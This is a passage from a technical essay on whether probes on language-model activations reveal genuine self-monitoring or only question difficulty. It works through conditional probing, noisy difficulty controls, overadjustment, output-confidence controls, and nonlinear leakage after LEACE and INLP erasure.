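where *Perf* is a probe's performance on held-out cases. This can mislead when activations and baseline hold different parts of the information. Imagine activations that encode a word's part of speech only where the word itself leaves it open. They would score worse than the word alone, because most words are unambiguous, and the subtraction would hide what they add. Conditional probing gives the baseline to both probes:

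*Perf([B; A]) − Perf([B; 0])*

The brackets mean that the two vectors are joined end to end, and the 0 is a placeholder that carries no information. If performance is negative log loss, the result estimates the conditional V-information:

*Iᵥ(A → Y | B) = Hᵥ(Y | B) − Hᵥ(Y | B, A)*

Hewitt and colleagues used this to test the earlier suggestion that ELMo's first layer looks better on parts of speech partly because it makes words easier to identify. With ordinary subtraction, the first layer scored 0.20 bits and the second 0.16. After conditioning on the word embeddings, they scored 0.22 and 0.20, so the first layer's lead shrank by about half.

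The same formula works for input difficulty. Let *B* be a difficulty score, such as the share of other models that get the question wrong, and let *Y* be whether this model gets it wrong. The gain is then how much the activations improve the predictions of a probe that already has the score. In the trivia experiments with Llama 3.1 8B, the text predictor beat the probe on activations, so subtracting the text predictor's performance from the probe's gives a negative number. The activations could still add information to the text. To find out, researchers would have to train a predictor on both and check whether it beats the one trained on text alone.

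A positive gain over the baseline still depends on how well the probe can use the baseline's inputs. Suppose errors are rare up to a certain difficulty and common above it. A linear probe given difficulty as a single number cannot reproduce that jump. If the activations have a direction for "very hard", adding them will raise accuracy even though they only supply difficulty in a form the probe can use more easily. Splitting the difficulty score into bands would let the baseline probe fit the jump.

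The baseline should also get the same type of probe as the activations. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) tested whether CLIP, a model that links images and text, encodes spatial relations in text. In early layers, a multilayer probe scored higher than a linear one, reaching up to 0.214 on the paper's scale. But the same type of multilayer probe scored 0.218 on a plain list of the words in each text, so CLIP's activations gave it no advantage. A linear probe on the word list scored 0.359, which shows that extra capacity can also lower a score.

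### Why linear probes are the default

*Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) reconstructs a biological argument that neuroscientists give for using only linear decoders. On many accounts, a neuron roughly takes a weighted sum of the signals it receives from other neurons. A linear decoder does the same, so a single downstream neuron could plausibly read, in one step, anything the decoder can. A nonlinear decoder might extract information that the brain cannot use.

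Ritchie and colleagues object that linear decoders are "informationally greedy" too, because they exploit any weighted sum that separates the conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. In one brain-imaging study, a decoder identified the direction of motion with 86 percent accuracy from the primary visual cortex but only 65 percent from V5/MT+, an area specialised for motion. A decoder can also miss information that is present. In macaques, a decoder could not recover the identity of a face from brain images of certain face-selective areas, although single-neuron recordings showed that neurons there represent it strongly.

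Part of this problem comes from brain imaging, which averages over many neurons, but a probe on a language model reads the same numbers that the next layer receives. Saurez and colleagues also argue from the architecture that attention and the output layer take in activations through linear maps, so a feature passed on this way must lie in a fixed set of directions. But their theorem covers only features that a linear map can recover. A transformer's MLP blocks can compute an XOR in one step, so the model can read features that a linear probe can't.

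The greed objection applies to language models as well as brains. Researchers train a probe's weights to fit their labels, while the model's weights are already fixed. A successful linear probe shows that some linear readout could extract the signal, but the model itself may contain no such readout.

### When the signal depends on the probe

If a remaining signal appears only with a multilayer probe, the model may encode it nonlinearly, or the probe may be computing it. In the second case, Barez and colleagues call the property "computable from" the activations without being encoded in them. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) shows how easily the two can be confused. It used a two-layer probe to look for task information that simpler decoders had missed. As a control, it trained an identical probe on random labels that stayed the same for each item across eight prompt templates. Without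 that control, the paper would have wrongly counted object colours as decodable in all six models.

The XOR problem would remain even if a probe passed such a control. Researchers can reduce it by giving the same multilayer probe the question's text, or the activations of an untrained copy of the model. They can also try linear probes on later layers. If the model itself combines the pieces of information, the result may become linearly readable there, as it would in the two-language example once some layer compared the languages. If linear probes don't find the result in any later layer, the self-monitoring interpretation has less support, though the model could still encode the result nonlinearly.

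For someone who only wants to catch errors, it matters little whether a probe reads a signal already present in the model or computes part of it. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025), for example, replaces a linear probe with a multilayer one to flag individual tokens of made-up content.

A signal that a linear probe finds only after training on a lot of data is harder to interpret. The model may represent it along one direction that varies little compared with the rest of the activation. Or the probe may be adding up hundreds of weak cues about topic, wording and length, each of which takes many examples to estimate. Both explanations predict slow learning, so plotting accuracy against the number of training examples doesn't distinguish them. A better test is to train the same probe on the question's text with the same amounts of data, since weak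 cues from the wording should help there too.

When linear and multilayer probes do equally well, the multilayer probe's extra capacity is probably not producing the signal. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026), nonlinear probes were more accurate overall but led to the same conclusions about models and layers, so the paper used linear probes for its main experiments. With a few hundred examples, though, equal scores may only mean that the multilayer probe overfitted.

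The trivia probe is a difference between two averages, so it has even less capacity to compute the signal itself. Its accuracy is therefore good evidence that the signal is linearly readable, though the signal may still be a fact about the question.

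## Incomplete controls: difficulty that was measured badly or not at all

The argument's third premise is that the controls removed the confounds. A linear probe tested on new questions may satisfy the first two premises and still succeed only because hard questions produce errors. To rule this out, researchers have to select cases of equal difficulty or adjust for difficulty statistically. Both approaches usually leave some differences in difficulty uncontrolled, because nobody has a perfect measure of difficulty.

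### Ways of controlling for difficulty

Researchers can control for difficulty by matching right and wrong answers that have the same difficulty score. If the score has only three tiers, the wrong answers in the middle tier may still come from its harder end and the right answers from its easier end. Finer tiers reduce this problem but leave fewer cases to match.

Losing cases can weaken a result. In *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse*, Rane, de Man and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on brain scans from a study of about 1,200 adolescents. Participants' sex and recruitment site also predicted alcohol misuse, and both could be inferred from the scans. When the researchers balanced the groups by discarding participants, they lost 100 to 250 training cases and the main result stopped being significant. They instead repeated cases from the smaller groups,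 which balances the training data but adds no new people.

Another option is to add a difficulty score to the baseline and measure what the activations contribute beyond it, as in conditional probing. This controls only for the difficulty that the score captures, and only if the combined probe gives the score enough weight. In earlier versions of the Ouro study, Kirin compressed 24,576 activation values and a handful of surface features together, using a method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most. In one dataset, the surface features kept only 0.011 percent of the weight, so the combined probe scored like one trained on activations alone. Kirin later compressed only the activations and added the other features afterwards.

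Researchers can also regress difficulty out of the activations, as Di Cicco did with prompt length. When Rane and colleagues regressed out a confound, some nonlinear classifiers could still detect it, because linear regression removes only linear effects. They warn that regression can also remove useful signal that correlates with the confound.

Kirin compared right and wrong attempts at the same question, which requires no difficulty score. The attempts can still differ in other ways, such as how quickly they reach an answer. The design also excludes questions the model always gets right or always gets wrong.

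### What a noisy difficulty score leaves behind

Suppose a probe's score *S* correlates at 0.7 with a question's true difficulty *D*. The outcome *Y*, whether the model gets the question wrong, also correlates at 0.7 with *D*, and nothing else links *S* and *Y*. The correlation between *S* and *Y* is then 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, all of it due to difficulty.

Researchers can't observe *D*, so they control for a score *Z*, which equals true difficulty plus random error. The reliability of *Z*, written ρ, is the share of its variance that comes from *D*. Its correlation with *D* is √ρ, so its correlation with both *S* and *Y* is 0.7√ρ. The partial correlation, which is what remains between *S* and *Y* after controlling for *Z*, is

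*r(S, Y | Z) = [r(S, Y) − r(S, Z) r(Y, Z)] / √[(1 − r(S, Z)²)(1 − r(Y, Z)²)]*

Substituting the values above gives

*r(S, Y | Z) = 0.49(1 − ρ) / (1 − 0.49ρ)*

This is zero only if ρ is 1. The last two columns below show roughly how often a significance test at the 5 percent level would falsely detect a link between probe and outcome beyond difficulty.

| Reliability of the difficulty score | Remaining correlation | False positives, 200 questions | False positives, 2,000 questions |
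|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32 | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.7 | 0.22 | 89% | over 99% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 23% | 98% |
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 5% |

Reliabilities in this range are realistic. Suppose researchers measure difficulty by whether another model gets the question wrong. If two models are each right on 70 percent of questions and agree on 80 percent, about the rate that Ashuach and colleagues found for factual questions, their results have a correlation of 0.52. If shared difficulty alone produces this correlation and affects both models equally, 0.52 is also the reliability of one model's result as a measure of difficulty. Averaging over more models raises the reliability to about 0.69 for two and about 0.90 for eight, by the Spearman-Brown formula, which gives the reliability of an average of similar measurements. With two comparison models, a probe that detects only difficulty could keep a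 partial correlation of about 0.22 with the model's errors.

Human difficulty scores are a poor measure of difficulty for models, because problems that are hard for people are not always hard for models. Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes predicted a model's failures better than human scores did, but a probe that detected only how hard problems are for models in general could do the same. The result is therefore weaker evidence of self-monitoring.

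### Why a larger sample makes the false conclusion more certain

Social scientists face this problem whenever they control for something like income or education using a rough measure. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates it with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths over 120 summer days. Hot weather increases both, and in one simulated dataset their correlation was 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4, reduced it only to 0.33. The partial correlation was still statistically significant in 92 percent of 10,000 repetitions.

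They also calculated how often such errors should occur in studies of different sizes. With 3,000 cases, underlying correlations of 0.3 and a reliability of 0.8, the false-positive rate was 16 percent instead of the intended 5 percent. With 30,000 cases it was 25 percent, even though the underlying correlations were only 0.2. Lowering the reliability to 0.4 raised the two rates to 48 and 76 percent.

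A larger sample reduces sampling error but not the measurement error in the difficulty score. In the example with a reliability of 0.9, adding questions moves the estimate toward 0.09 instead of the correct value of zero, and the confidence interval narrows around 0.09. Probing datasets can contain thousands of questions or hundreds of thousands of tokens. At that size, we would expect a tiny p-value for the remaining signal even if the probe reads only difficulty.

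Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which treat the true confound as an unobserved variable and each measurement as that variable plus error. They compared this approach with ordinary regression using data from 604 people who had completed two personality questionnaires. Psychologists think three of the traits, including extraversion, are essentially the same in both questionnaires. In ordinary regressions, the two versions of each trait still appeared to contribute separately to predicting many everyday behaviours, but in the structural models the versions of those three traits almost never did.

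When researchers have only one measure and don't know its reliability, Westfall and Yarkoni suggest repeating the analysis over a range of assumed values. For a probe and a single difficulty score, the corrected correlation reaches zero when the reliability is

*ρ = r(S, Z) r(Y, Z) / r(S, Y)*

If this threshold is 0.4, difficulty can explain the whole remaining signal only if the score measures difficulty very poorly, whereas at 0.9 it could do so even if the score is good. The calculation assumes that relationships are linear and that errors in the difficulty score are unrelated to the probe or the outcome.

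In *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025) derived the general form of the partial correlation above. They showed that when the predictor is measured accurately, this correlation always shrinks as the measure of the confound improves, so a mediocre difficulty score is better than a terrible one. Westfall and Yarkoni had reported that false positives are most common when reliability is moderate, but Zoh, Thomas and colleagues traced that pattern to an assumption that the predictor and the confound are always equally reliable.

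### Controlling for something the signal causes

Difficulty is a suitable control because it is a property of the question and exists before the model processes it. Output confidence, the probability that a model gives to its preferred next token, also predicts errors, but unlike difficulty, it results from the model's own processing.

Suppose a model has an internal state that registers when its answer is unreliable, and this state lowers its output confidence. The state has a correlation of 0.5 with errors and 0.9 with low confidence, and confidence is related to errors only through the state. Controlling for confidence then reduces the correlation between the state and errors from 0.5 to 0.24. If the state's correlation with low confidence is 0.99, it falls to 0.08. The probe detects the state the researchers were looking for, but the control removes most of the state's correlation with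 errors because the model expresses the state in its output.

Statistical tests cannot show whether a control is appropriate. Zoh and colleagues point out that researchers use the same test whether a variable is a common cause, a step through which an effect passes, or a competing predictor. The correlations can be identical in all three cases.

Epidemiologists call the resulting error overadjustment bias. *Not always towards the null*, an article on the subject, lists four kinds of variable that can produce it. All four have counterparts in probing:

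- *A mediator* lies on the path from the cause to the outcome. If an internal state makes the model stop reasoning early and stopping early produces an error, controlling for when it stopped hides the state's effect.
- *A collider* is something that two other variables both influence. The length of an answer may depend on both the question's difficulty and the model's uncertainty, and comparing only answers of equal length can then create a correlation between the two.
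- *An instrument* affects the predictor but is related to the outcome only through it. Prompt formatting might change a probe's score without changing the model's success. If formatting has a correlation of 0.5 with the score, removing its influence raises the false correlation of 0.49 in the earlier example to 0.57.
- *A descendant of the outcome* is a consequence of it, such as whether the model later corrects its answer.

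*Statistical Control Requires Causal Justification* warns that badly chosen controls can leave an estimate more biased than no controls would. Researchers therefore can't make a probing result safer just by controlling for every available variable.

The right controls also depend on the purpose. Kirin tested whether the early probe on Ouro could help decide which finished answers to trust. The baseline included each answer's length and confidence, features of the question, and how many other attempts gave the same answer. The probe added nothing measurable to this baseline. This is the right comparison for someone who can wait for all the attempts to finish, but it controls for too much to be a good test of self-monitoring, because an early internal state could influence the length, confidence and agreement of the later answers.

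### Removing output confidence

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, studied how much of a probe's signal remains after controlling for output confidence. The study used ordinary text instead of questions. For each token, it measured the model's loss, which is high if the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Carmichael then took four steps:

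1. Fit a linear regression that predicts loss from the probability of the model's preferred token and the overall size of the activation.
2. Label each token by whether its loss was higher or lower than the regression predicted.
3. Train a linear probe to predict this label from the activation at a chosen layer.
4. Measure the rank correlation between the probe's score and the loss on other text, with and without controls.

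The table shows the results for three models. The nonlinear control replaces the regression's straight-line adjustment with a small neural network given the same two variables. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

| Controls | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Qwen 2.5 7B | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.514 | 0.650 | 0.175 |
| Confidence and activation size | 0.289 | 0.240 | 0.107 |
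| The same two, nonlinear | 0.319 | 0.259 | 0.120 |
| The same two, plus entropy | 0.211 | 0.103 | 0.035 |

Controlling for confidence and activation size removed an average of 60.3 percent of the raw correlation across 14 models (range 43.8 to 75.8 percent). Almost all of this reduction came from controlling for confidence, since activation size made hardly any difference on its own. The remaining correlation did not come from chance or from how Carmichael constructed the labels. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored only about 0.014 on GPT-2.

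Controlling for entropy then removed another 27 percent of what was left on GPT-2 and more than half on Qwen. Entropy is worth including because, if a model's probabilities are accurate, it equals the expected loss on the next token. The probability of the most likely token is a cruder summary of the same distribution, so controlling for it alone misses some of the information about loss in the output.

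A further control used a small neural network trained to predict loss from the last layer's activations. Adding it to the two standard controls, without entropy, left a correlation of 0.140 on GPT-2 and 0.137 on Qwen 2.5 7B. Carmichael takes this as evidence that the middle layers contain information that is not available from the output side. The Qwen result is a reason for some caution, because entropy alone left a smaller correlation (0.103) than the trained network did. Entropy can be calculated from the last layer's activations, so the network probably missed some of what they contain. Making the network up to eight times as wide did not change the result.

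The remaining signal also varied between models on the same text. Among the Pythia models, which share training data and most of their training procedure, the 1-billion-parameter version scored 0.246 and the 1.4-billion version only 0.106, although the larger one predicted text better. Early in training, the 1.4-billion model had scored 0.314. The text's difficulty alone cannot explain the gap between the two models, but one might represent difficulty in a form that is easier for a probe to read.

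Most of these controls concern the model's output, not how hard the text is for models in general. Carmichael also controlled for two rough measures of difficulty, how common each token is and how predictable it is from the previous one. Some signal remained. The GPT-2 probe was trained on Wikipedia text but scored higher on Python code (0.539) than on Wikipedia text (0.288). Carmichael suggests that the signal may reflect how hard it is to predict structure, such as closing brackets and indentation, which would make it a first-order fact about the input. Researchers could test this by controlling for other models' loss on the same tokens.

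The practical gain over confidence was small. When the probe and a confidence monitor each flagged 20 percent of tokens, the probe alone caught 14.9 percent of GPT-2's errors (tokens with above-median loss). Replacing the probe with random flagging would have given 13.0 percent. The probes could barely detect confidently wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions, with AUROCs between 0.499 and 0.568 for three models.

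Carmichael states that the method measures what a linear probe can extract, "not what the model's own computation uses". Controlling for the output makes the remaining signal a poor guide to what the model uses. If a middle-layer signal lowers the model's confidence, the model is using it, but the control removes that part of the signal. The 0.140 that remains on GPT-2 is information that two measures of the model's output did not capture, so it is less likely than the rest to have influenced the next token, though it could still influence later tokens. The study gives good evidence that raw probe scores overlap heavily with output confidence, but it doesn't show that the overlapping part is unrelated to self-monitoring.

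### Holding the question fixed

Kirin's study of Ouro used both a difficulty baseline and comparisons within a question. In the main task, Ouro made four attempts at each logic puzzle, using a few facts and rules to judge a statement as true, false or unknown. In an earlier test, the probe read everything before the final answer line. An audit found that 56 percent of the gradable answers had already stated the correct conclusion by then, so that probe might have been checking an answer instead of predicting one.

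The newer test, which stopped after 48 tokens, avoided this problem. On 412 held-out attempts, 45 of them wrong, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.758. Token confidence, based on the probabilities of the words the model had written so far, reached 0.515.

However, token confidence does not measure difficulty. On the same attempts, prompt length and the number of required reasoning steps gave 0.686 without any activations. Kirin therefore generated 1,164 new puzzles and fixed the analysis in advance. The new baseline combined token confidence with six properties of each puzzle: prompt length, the numbers of required reasoning steps, variables, facts and rules, and which option was correct.

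| Information given to the predictor | AUROC on the new puzzles |
|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.530 |
| Activations | 0.683 |
| Token confidence and puzzle features | 0.681 |
| All of these | 0.734 |

The activations added 0.153 over token confidence alone. Once the baseline included the puzzle features, they added 0.053, with a 95 percent interval from −0.006 to 0.109. Part of the change may come from a different method of combining the features. The result also depended on how the computer broke ties when dividing the puzzles into groups. The interval excluded zero in 16 of 31 random ways of breaking them.

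Even a clear gain of 0.053 would not have ruled out difficulty as the explanation. Prompt length and the number of rules are measured without error, but together they capture a puzzle's difficulty imperfectly. Two puzzles with the same length and number of rules can differ in difficulty, for example because one contains a misleading rule, and the activations might reflect that difference.

Comparing attempts at the same puzzle removes this possibility. On 73 held-out pairs of a right and a wrong attempt, the probe was correct on 74 percent (interval 64 to 83 percent). The baseline was correct on 52 percent, as expected, since the puzzle features are the same for both attempts. The pairs came from only 43 puzzles. A later check covered all 237 such pairs in the dataset, always using a probe that was not trained on the puzzle being scored, and the probe was correct on 71 percent.

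The timing of the answers might explain this result. In 78 percent of the 237 pairs, the wrong attempt stated its final answer sooner than the right one. The probe ranked 76 percent of those pairs correctly, but only 52 percent of the others. The probe used only the first 48 tokens, and the final answer almost always came later, but those tokens apparently contained signs of when it would come. Kirin suggests that the model may be hurrying toward a wrong answer.

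It's unclear whether timing should count as a confound. If hurrying causes the error, a probe that detects hurrying is picking up part of what makes the answer wrong, and controlling for timing would remove that signal. But a state can reflect how the model is solving the puzzle, including whether it is hurrying, without representing the answer as unreliable.

The text also showed the signs of hurrying. A simple classifier that used only the words and letter sequences in the prompt and the first 48 tokens ranked 75 percent of the held-out pairs correctly. DeBERTa, the fine-tuned language model that did about as well as the probe, got 72 percent.

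The result has not yet been replicated elsewhere. On grade-school maths problems, the probe ranked 53 percent of 253 pairs correctly, with an interval from 45 to 61 percent. On a version of Ouro without the last stage of training, it ranked 57 percent of 102 logic-puzzle pairs correctly, with an interval from 46 to 67 percent. Both intervals include chance but are too wide to rule out a modest effect. In many attempts, that version of Ouro was still adding invented answer options when the probe read its activations, so the activations may have contained little reasoning to assess.

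## Nonlinear leakage of features that were supposedly removed

Even if researchers could measure difficulty perfectly, the usual methods would remove only part of it from the activations. Most of these methods are forms of linear erasure, which edits activations so that no linear classifier can predict a chosen feature from them. Nonlinearly encoded information about the feature can survive the edit and raise a probe's score, which is called nonlinear leakage.

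### Two methods of linear erasure

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2020, removes a feature one direction at a time:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the feature, such as whether a question is hard. Its weights define a direction *w*.
2. Remove each activation's component along that direction by replacing *h* with *h − w(w·h)/(w·w)*.
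3. Train a new classifier on the edited activations and remove its direction too.
4. Continue until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common class.

One round of INLP rarely removes all the linear information about a feature. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and hard and easy questions are equally common. The first number averages 1 on hard questions and −1 on easy ones, and the second averages 0 on both. Both have normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The best linear classifier subtracts half the second number from the first, which cancels some of the noise and gives an AUROC of 0.95. After INLP removes that direction, a new classifier can still reach 0.70. A second round removes the only direction left, so INLP deletes both numbers even though only the first differed on average between hard and easy questions.

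INLP wastes more dimensions in real models. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) tried to use it to remove 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT's activations. After 20 rounds, INLP had deleted 360 of 768 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one. They also cite Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), who showed by experiment and by proof that INLP needlessly damages parts of the activation unrelated to the feature.

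LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, deleted only 17 dimensions in the same test. It relies on a theorem that linear classifiers can't predict a feature if and only if the average activation is the same for every class of the feature. Equivalently, every number in the activation has zero covariance with the feature.

Equal class averages are enough because a linear score's average over a class is the score of that class's average activation. If the average activations are equal, every linear score has the same average in every class. Under any convex loss, such as log loss or squared error, no linear predictor can then do better than giving the same answer every time. If the average activations differ, a linear classifier can use the difference. Activations with equal class averages are called linearly guarded.

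LEACE reaches this condition in one pass:

1. Calculate the average activation *μ*, the covariance matrix *Σ* of the activations, and a vector *c* with the covariance of each number and the feature.
2. Whiten the activations, which means centring and transforming them so that every direction has the same variance and no two directions are correlated.
3. Delete the direction along which the whitened activations covary with the feature. A feature with *k* classes can require up to *k − 1* directions.
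4. Reverse the whitening.

For a yes-or-no feature, the steps combine into

*r(h) = h − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c]*

LEACE changes the activations less, measured by mean squared distance, than any other linear edit that brings the covariance to zero. In the two-number example, it leaves the second number alone and replaces the first with half of the second, which is the best linear guess at the first.

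### Limits of the linear guarantee

The guarantee holds only for the data used to fit the eraser. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the error on new data grows with the ratio of dimensions to cases. Di Cicco's dataset has nearly six times as many dimensions per activation as programming tasks, so it would be poorly suited to fitting LEACE. The eraser could bring the covariance to exactly zero on the training tasks and leave it far from zero on the others.

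For a continuous feature, such as a difficulty score, the theorem covers only predictors judged by squared error. It also doesn't guarantee that every linear score has an AUROC of 0.5, since AUROC depends on rankings rather than class averages. Suppose a score is always 0 for easy questions, but for hard questions is 1 two-thirds of the time and −2 otherwise. Both classes average 0, but the AUROC is 0.67. This score would not help a probe trained to minimise log loss, but it might help one chosen for its AUROC.

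The guarantee can also fail when one classifier takes another's output as its input. Ravfogel and colleagues (2023), whose definition of guardedness Belrose and colleagues generalize, found that the class probabilities of a linear classifier can leak the erased feature to a second classifier. Turning scores into probabilities is nonlinear, so the two classifiers together act as a nonlinear classifier.

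### Difficulty that a linear probe can still read

A linear probe can still use information about a feature after linear erasure. For example, let difficulty *d* be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the activation be *(d, d²)*. The first number has a covariance of 2/3 with *d*. The second has a covariance of zero, because *d²* is equally large for the easiest and hardest questions. LEACE therefore sets the first number to zero and keeps the second, after which no linear predictor of *d* can do better than a constant.

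| Difficulty *d* | Activation | After erasure | Model fails at both extremes | Model fails only on the hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | yes | no |
| 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | no | no |
| 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | yes | yes |

If the model fails at both extremes, the label equals *d²*, and a linear probe on the edited activations predicts it perfectly. The activations encode only difficulty, but this result would look like a strong signal that survived the removal of difficulty. If the model fails only on the hardest questions, which is more realistic, the probe's AUROC is still 0.75. Linear erasure stops a linear probe from predicting *d*, but the probe can still predict failure when failure depends on *d* in a curved or stepwise way.

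The same problem could affect Di Cicco's result. Subtracting a straight-line fit to prompt length leaves zero covariance with length on the data used for the fit. But if the activations have a direction for "unusually long prompt", part of that signal would remain, and the linear probe could use it.

Erasing difficulty as a set of categories prevents this. With *d* coded as three classes, LEACE has to make all three average activations equal, and in the example it deletes both numbers. More generally, the covariance between the activation *h* and failure *Y* has two parts, where *B* is the difficulty band:

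*Cov(h, Y) = E[Cov(h, Y | B)] + Cov(E[h | B], E[Y | B])*

The first part is the average covariance within bands, and the second comes from differences between bands. After LEACE erases the bands, *E[h | B]* is the same for every band, so the second part is zero. A linear probe can then only use differences within bands, which can include differences in difficulty that the bands are too coarse to capture.

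A feature can also change the spread of an activation without changing its average. Suppose one number is 1 or −1 on easy questions and 3 or −3 on hard ones, with each sign equally likely. Both averages are zero, so LEACE changes nothing, even with difficulty coded as categories. A linear probe on that number is at chance, but a probe that squares it separates easy from hard perfectly. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, found such leakage in an image model, where a quadratic probe recovered information that LEACE had left in the covariance of the activations.

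Later layers of a model can do the squaring, so if researchers edit an activation and let the model continue running, a linear probe on a later layer may decode difficulty again. Belrose and colleagues therefore propose concept scrubbing, which fits LEACE at the first layer, passes the edited activations to the second, fits LEACE again there, and continues this way through the last layer.

Some studies use a more flexible model to remove a confound. In *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) tested five models on two collections of recordings to see whether activations contain a speaker's emotion or only simple acoustic cues that go with it. A linear decoder using three selected directions in the activations identified which of four emotions a speaker was expressing with an accuracy of 0.481 to 0.949.

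Peng and Nuchged then trained boosted decision trees to predict each activation's position along these directions from 20 acoustic measurements, and subtracted the predictions. Accuracy fell to between 0.347 and 0.752, but stayed above the chance level of 0.25 in all ten cases. Decision trees can fit curves and steps, so this method would have removed both numbers in the *(d, d²)* example. It would not have removed a difference in spread, because it subtracts only a predicted average. Peng and Nuchged also note that acoustic properties they did not measure may contribute, so their result rules out the simplest use of the measured cues but not every acoustic explanation.

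### When removing a confound adds it

Regressing out a confound can even add information about it to data that held none. In *Confound-leakage*, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this with an extreme case, where the confound was the label itself and successful removal should leave nothing useful for predicting it. They trained a small decision tree to predict which bank customers would take out a term deposit. Its AUROC rose from 0.75 on the original data to 0.98 after they regressed the label out of every feature.

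This could have meant that regression had uncovered a real pattern. To check, Hamdan and colleagues first shuffled each feature among the customers, which destroyed any link to the label. The tree then scored 0.48 without regression and 0.99 with it, so regression must have supplied the information.

Regressing out a confound can leak information about it into the features, because the regression subtracts a number that depends on the confound. With a yes-or-no confound, it subtracts each group's average. Consider a feature that is always 0 or 1 and averages 0.50 in one group and 0.51 in the other. After subtraction, its possible values are −0.50 and 0.50 in the first group, and −0.51 and 0.49 in the second, so each value occurs in only one group. A linear classifier can't use this, since both groups average zero, but a decision tree can split between the values. In a simulation of this kind,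 the AUROC rose from 0.52 to 1.00.

The shape of the data can have the same effect. If a feature's distribution has two peaks in one group and one peak in the other, subtracting the averages can move the single peak into the gap between the other two. A nonlinear learner can then identify the group by checking whether a value lies in the gap. This leakage grows with the number of features. A random forest (many decision trees combined) explained 23 percent of the label's variance after regression when it had 100 skewed features with no connection to the label, and none when the 100 features were normally distributed.

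Leakage can also occur when the confound is only correlated with the label. Hamdan and colleagues also tried to identify people with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder from 6,016 speech features. Regressing out age, sex, education and a depression score raised a random forest's AUROC from 0.71 to 0.86. The main cause was the depression score, which correlated with the diagnosis at 0.61. When they regressed out that score alone, the random forest reached 0.84 even on shuffled features.

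Kuhles, Hamdan and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance*, which used 264 features of speech to predict how 231 healthy people performed on cognitive tests. After they regressed out age, sex and education, predictions improved for the two best-predicted measures, both from a test in which people connect numbered or lettered points in order. For the simpler part of the test, the model explained 26 percent of the variance, but about a fifth of 1,000 runs with shuffled speech features did at least as well. They write that without these checks they would have reported a plausible link between speech and mental flexibility, in agreement with earlier studies.

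These results matter most for studies that regress a confound out of activations and then use a multilayer probe. Activations have thousands of dimensions, and many language models store them in 16-bit formats with only two to four significant digits. In Hamdan and colleagues' tests on ten public datasets, again with the label as the confound, regressing out the confound improved the predictions of multilayer networks on seven. Linear models showed no such gains, so confound leakage is unlikely to explain the signal that Di Cicco's linear probe kept.

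LEACE largely avoids this problem. Regression uses a new case's confound value to edit its activation, but LEACE, once fitted, uses only the activation, so it can't write in a value it never receives. He et al. tested a regression method that others had proposed for protecting patient information in medical images. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a multilayer classifier detected the supposedly removed attribute better after regression than in the original data, with an AUROC 0.066 to 0.142 higher.

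### Leakage when the label is held fixed

That last comparison, within a single diagnosis, can reveal conditional leakage, which is what He and colleagues call leakage that a test on all the data misses. They studied activations that image models produce from chest X-rays. Hospitals might share these activations so that others can train classifiers for a collapsed lung, but the activations can also reveal whether the patient has a chest tube, a sign of past treatment. A collapsed lung was visible in 88 percent of the X-rays with a tube and 11 percent of those without.

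After LEACE erased the tube from the activations, classifiers that also received the diagnosis could still predict the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771. Two common checks did not reveal this. A linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5 on the data used for fitting, as LEACE guarantees. On new X-rays, the better of a linear and a multilayer classifier reached 0.804, below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone, so the activations seemed to contain nothing about the tube beyond what the diagnosis implied.

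He and colleagues found similar results on photographs of faces. They tested four image models on 85 pairs of facial attributes, erasing one attribute and treating the other as the label. On new faces, a linear classifier for the erased attribute reached 0.538 to 0.554, while a multilayer classifier reached 0.863 to 0.903. With the label held fixed, the better of the two still reached 0.860 to 0.900. Most of this leakage was nonlinear and depended little on the link between the two attributes, which was weak for most pairs.

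Where the link is strong, linear erasure also has a side effect that matters for self-monitoring probes. Suppose a model gets 80 percent of hard questions and 20 percent of easy ones wrong, and a linear probe scores failures 1 point higher than successes of the same difficulty. After linear erasure of difficulty, the average score must be the same for hard and easy questions. Hard questions include more failures, which would raise their average by 0.6 points, so their scores have to be 0.6 points lower to compensate:

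| | Score if right | Score if wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Hard questions | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Difficulty has no effect on the average score, but among wrong answers the easy questions now score 1 and the hard ones 0.4. He and colleagues prove that if difficulty and failure are linked, a linear score that still predicts failure after linear erasure must also vary with difficulty among right answers, wrong answers or both. Conditional leakage alone is therefore not enough to dismiss a remaining signal. In the table the signal is genuine, because failures score higher than successes at each level of difficulty.

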